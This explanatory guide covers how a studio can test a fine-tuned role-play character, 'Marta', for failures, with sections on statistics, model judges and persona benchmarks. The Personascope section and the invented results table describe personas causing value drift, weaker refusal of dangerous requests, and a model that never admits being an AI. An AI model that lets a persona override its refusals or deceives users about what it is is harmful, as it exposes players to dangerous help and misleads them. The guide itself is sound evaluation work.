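Before the studio releases Marta, it needs to know which changes of topic, language or format make her fail, and whether training caused the failure. Graders can check her replies against her written target for each kind of question. This works best if the target is a list of yes-or-no items, like the checklists in TRACE Bench. For example, one item might be whether the amount of beef is right and another whether the reply sounds like Marta, so a reply with the right amount in the Assistant's voice would pass the first and fail the second.

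### Changing one thing at a time

The studio can start with 200 new galley questions in English that resemble the training data. It then makes copies of this set that each differ in one respect:

- Language: a translator puts the questions into Spanish.
- Format: the player asks Marta to put the answer in a letter.
- Length: the same questions come after 30 turns of conversation.
- Point in the story: the prompt says that the mutiny has already happened.

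Each copy of a question changes only one thing, so a lower score on a copy points to that change as the cause. This doesn't work for topic, because changing a question's topic from stew to tax makes it a different question. The starting model's score on the new questions helps show whether they are harder.

Ordinary conversation leaves much of a character untested, so Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote most of the questions in *CHARACTERBENCH* to test one quality at a time. For example, a user asks a character from seventeenth-century England whether it is familiar with computers, to see if it stays within the knowledge of the period.

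Some test questions may be near-copies of training examples, especially if the same language model wrote both. Software can find the most similar training example for each test question, and a person can then read the closest pairs and discard the copies. Developers can also hold back every example on one subject, such as fish, from training and use those examples only for testing.

### Three models to compare

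Testers should ask the same questions of the starting model, the starting model with Marta's character prompt, and the fine-tuned Marta with that prompt. The starting model's answers show which skills it had before fine-tuning. The prompted version's answers show how well it can play Marta without fine-tuning, and how much playing her weakens those skills.

If only the fine-tuned Marta gets a sum wrong, training probably caused the mistake. If the prompted Marta gets it wrong too, playing the role may be enough to cause it, and gentler training might not help. Testing the fine-tuned model without its character prompt shows whether it can still do the sum outside the role.

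The wording of a test also affects the result. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested five small Llama and Qwen models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 prompted personas, such as a lawyer or a young person. They tried 48 combinations of persona prompt, task wording and temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a persona's accuracy differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point between two combinations of settings. But of the questions that a persona answered correctly under at least one combination, it answered only 42 percent correctly under all 48. This measure is strict, because one mistake in 48 attempts counts as a failure. Still, many individual answers can change while average accuracy stays steady. Task wording mattered more than temperature, and the best and worst personas differed between a stable combination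 and an unstable one.

A studio should ask each question in several wordings. For multiple-choice questions, it can also reverse the order of the options, as *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) did with a depression questionnaire.

### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that the developer could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

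SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95 percent interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For 80 percent correct on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The interval therefore extends about 5.5 points either way, from 74.5 to 85.5 percent. Halving its width would take 800 questions.

Suppose the starting model gets 160 of 200 questions right (80 percent) and Marta gets 144 right (72 percent). If the two models answered different questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 4.3 points. The interval for the 8-point gap would run from −0.3 to 16.3, so the studio couldn't rule out that the models were equally good.

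If both models answered the same questions, the studio can also count how often they differed:

| | Marta right | Marta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 138 | 22 |
| Starting model wrong | 6 | 34 |

The gap comes entirely from the 28 questions, or 14 percent, that only one model got right. Its standard error is now

√((0.14 − 0.08²)/200) = 2.6 points,

and the interval runs from 2.9 to 13.1. The scores have not changed, but they now show a clear loss. Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the comparison removes this shared variation.

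These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the set consists of 40 questions in five wordings each, Marta may get all five versions of a question right or wrong together. In the worst case, the set gives only as much information as 40 questions, and the interval widens from ±5.5 to ±12.4 points. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one that assumes independence. The studio can avoid this mistake by averaging the scores for the five versions of each question and counting the average as one result.

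*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives to the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula fails most obviously at extreme scores. If Marta refuses all 20 dangerous requests in a test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if she could never fail. But a model that fails 14 percent of the time would refuse all 20 in about one test in 20. Similarly, 200 refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5 percent.

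### How well model judges agree with people

Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most researchers use a model judge. Some recent judges agree with people about role-play almost as well as people agree with each other. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority of three people in 90 to 100 percent of comparisons of the characters and 82 to 100 percent of comparisons of the simulated world, depending on the quality being judged. But one of the comparisons was between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older GPT-4o, which probably made the better performance easy to spot.

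Model judges agree with people more about facts than about style. In English tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.73 for factual accuracy but 0.22 for how engaging a character was. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's correlation with people was above 0.5 for meaning and 0.35 for style. *DREAM* (2026) reports good agreement between GPT-4o and human readers on whether characters leaked later events, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

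Telling the judge what to look for can help. When GPT-4o's prompt included the fact each question was meant to test, the correlation between its judgments and people's on the limits of a character's knowledge rose from 0.35 to 0.53. For Marta, the judge's instructions should include the correct amount of beef and the date of the scene.

People may disagree with a model judge because they also disagree with each other. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. People agreed with two model judges in 59 percent of ratings, but with each other in only 47 percent. They also called a tie in 22 percent of ratings, which the judges rarely did. But a judge can also give the same wrong grade every time. For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 replies and agreed almost perfectly,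 so any large disagreement with the judges was probably the judges' error.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, tested whether judge models have the more basic ability to identify who is speaking. In one example, Harry Potter is thinking about Ron, and an unnamed character answers him. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione because the reply sounded measured. The best model identified 68.8 percent of speakers, while people identified 90.8 percent on a sample of questions that one strong model had got wrong. *PersonaEval* includes only questions that another model found difficult, so judges should do better on ordinary dialogue. Two models fine-tuned for role-play did worse than the models they were built on, so a role-play model may be a poor choice of judge.

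### Correcting a judge's mistakes

The studio can check its judge by having people grade a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's grades. *ArcANE* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.92 between the judge's scores and people's scores, but the people saw the judge's verdict before scoring the replies, so this is not an independent check, as acknowledged in the paper.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge's errors with two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true share of good replies is θ, the judge will on average report

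p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A true score of 80 percent appears as 78, and a true score of 50 percent appears as 60, so a 30-point loss looks like 18 points. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The correction adds uncertainty, because the studio has to estimate both rates from replies that people have graded. With 100 good and 100 bad human-graded replies and 200 test questions, the interval around a score of 80 percent widens from 5.5 to about 13 points either way. For a single set of 200 questions, people might as well grade all the replies themselves. A judge is more useful when there are thousands of replies to grade.

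The judge's error rates can also differ between the models it compares. Suppose the starting model is right 80 percent of the time and Marta 70 percent, and the judge passes 90 percent of the correct replies from each. It passes 10 percent of the starting model's wrong replies but 50 percent of Marta's, because the persona's voice makes them more convincing. The overall pass rate is then 74 percent for the starting model and 78 percent for Marta, so the less accurate model scores higher.

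Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on biology questions. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could reverse the result of a comparison. The studio should therefore have people grade a separate sample of each model's answers.

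### Judges and classifiers that respond to style

To test whether Marta's voice sways the judge, the studio can write four versions of each test answer: right and wrong, each in her voice and in plain English. A judge that grades only the arithmetic should give both right versions the same mark. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes a similar test called RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in three styles, from concise text to long formatted text.

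Judges can also favor longer replies, replies in a particular position and their own writing. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) tried to limit these effects by combining the scores of three judges from different companies and hiding the persona prompt from them. Averaging several judges' scores will not remove a preference they all share. When a judge compares two replies, the studio can run the comparison in both orders and average the results, as Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did in *FURINA*.

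A trained classifier needs testing on every format the studio uses it for. The classifier in the email experiment, for example, was trained only on chat. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, tested general reward models on pairs of role-play replies that people had ranked. Two of the models picked the preferred reply slightly less than half the time, which is no better than chance. A reward model trained on role-play preferences picked it 88.3 percent of the time. However, its training data came partly from the same collections as the test, so it may do worse on a new game.

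The studio should have people label a sample of emails, letters or game commands before it relies on a classifier's scores for them. Giving the classifier a label for text with no recognizable persona would also stop it from assigning one to a neutral email.

A single score can mislead even when the grades it combines are accurate. Wu and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-32B reason before it replied raised its Chinese role-play score from 63.1 to 69.1, but the model also hallucinated more. The combined score for ReverieMem gives zero to a model that refuses everything, which avoids one such problem. The studio should still report the separate results, because a combined score cannot show which kind of mistake became more common.

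### Personascope: how deeply a model adopts a persona

*Personascope*, which Berczi, Kim and colleagues released as a work in progress in June 2026, tests whether a model keeps a persona under pressure and whether the persona changes its conduct. It has 30 test items, and GPT-4.1 judges the replies. Two scores, each from 0 to 1, summarize the main results:

- Persona-adoption depth measures how consistently the model identifies as the character. One question asks it to step out of any role and say who it is "as the language model you actually are".
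- Value drift measures how far the persona makes the model's behavior more harmful. Five of its six parts cover refusals and ethical questions. The sixth checks whether a character from the past claims modern knowledge, such as how to program in Python.

The researchers used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort. All the versions in the table introduced themselves as Voldemort, but their scores differed greatly.

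| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to a marker in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Adopting a persona deeply did not always change the model's values. A model prompted to be Marie Curie scored high on depth but showed almost no drift. When the system prompt said only "You are Lord Voldemort", without telling the model to answer in character, depth was still 0.85 but drift fell to 0.18. Depth also varied between models. With a system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35.

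The strong results from the system prompt seem to conflict with Maiya and colleagues' finding that trained personalities were easier to recognize than prompted ones when users told the model to stop role-playing. But their models had only 4 to 8 billion weights and may have followed character prompts less reliably than GPT-4.1. The two studies also used different fine-tuning data, and neither separates the effect of the data from that of the model. The system prompt's results still give a studio good reason to test a prompted Marta before paying for training.

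Most of the scores rest on only eight samples per item. The intervals do not cover variation between training runs, judge decisions or wordings, and wording had a large effect. The fine-tuned Voldemort explained away his modern knowledge in character at a rate of 0.94 with leading questions and 0.55 with open ones. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second judge hardly changed the depth scores and lowered the highest drift score from 0.64 to 0.58.

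Measuring value drift would also miss many of Marta's possible faults, such as bad arithmetic. High depth can be a fault too, because a model that never admits to being an AI could deceive a user who sincerely asks whether it is one.

### Reading a results table

The table below gives invented results for Marta. Each set has 200 questions, and people graded every reply. "Content" is the percentage of replies that gave the right answer or, for dangerous requests, refused. The change is the fine-tuned Marta's content score minus the starting model's, in percentage points, with a paired 95 percent interval. All other scores are also percentages.

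| Question set | Content: starting model | Content: prompted Marta | Content: fine-tuned Marta | Change | Voice: prompted Marta | Voice: fine-tuned Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galley questions in English | 92 | 91 | 94 | +2 (−2 to +6) | 80 | 97 |
| The same in Spanish | 90 | 89 | 87 | −3 (−8 to +2) | 76 | 38 |
| The same, answered in a letter | 91 | 90 | 89 | −2 (−6 to +2) | 72 | 60 |
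| The same after 30 turns | 91 | 86 | 90 | −1 (−5 to +3) | 51 | 92 |
| The same after the mutiny | 89 | 87 | 75 | −14 (−20 to −8) | 79 | 95 |
| Arithmetic | 88 | 74 | 73 | −15 (−21 to −9) | 70 | 94 |
| Dangerous requests | 98 | 97 | 84 | −14 (−19 to −9) | 66 | 90 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 95 | 94 | 96 | +1 (−2 to +4) | 78 | 95 |

On English galley questions, training greatly improved the voice and had no clear effect on content. It helped especially in long conversations, where the prompted Marta often stopped sounding like herself. In Spanish, the fine-tuned Marta still gives mostly correct answers but sounds like herself only half as often as the prompted version. The studio could add Spanish examples to her training data, or use the prompted version for Spanish-speaking players in the meantime.

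Performance drops by about the same amount after the mutiny and on arithmetic, but probably for different reasons. After the mutiny, the prompted Marta does nearly as well as the starting model, so training is the likely cause. The studio should read the wrong answers to see whether the fine-tuned Marta still talks as if the old captain were in command. On arithmetic, the prompted Marta does as badly as the fine-tuned one, which suggests that playing Marta is enough to cause the mistakes. Training on examples of her doing sums correctly in character may help more than lowering the learning rate.

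With eight comparisons, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one interval will exclude zero even if training changed nothing. Chance can't reasonably explain the three large losses, which are each more than four standard errors from zero. But the intervals don't show how much the scores would vary if the studio trained Marta again, so the studio should repeat the training before giving much weight to a difference of a few points between two versions.

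The average content score over all eight sets falls only from 92 to 86, but the fine-tuned Marta failed to refuse 32 of the 200 dangerous requests, compared with four for the starting model. The studio should fix this before release, however good her voice is.
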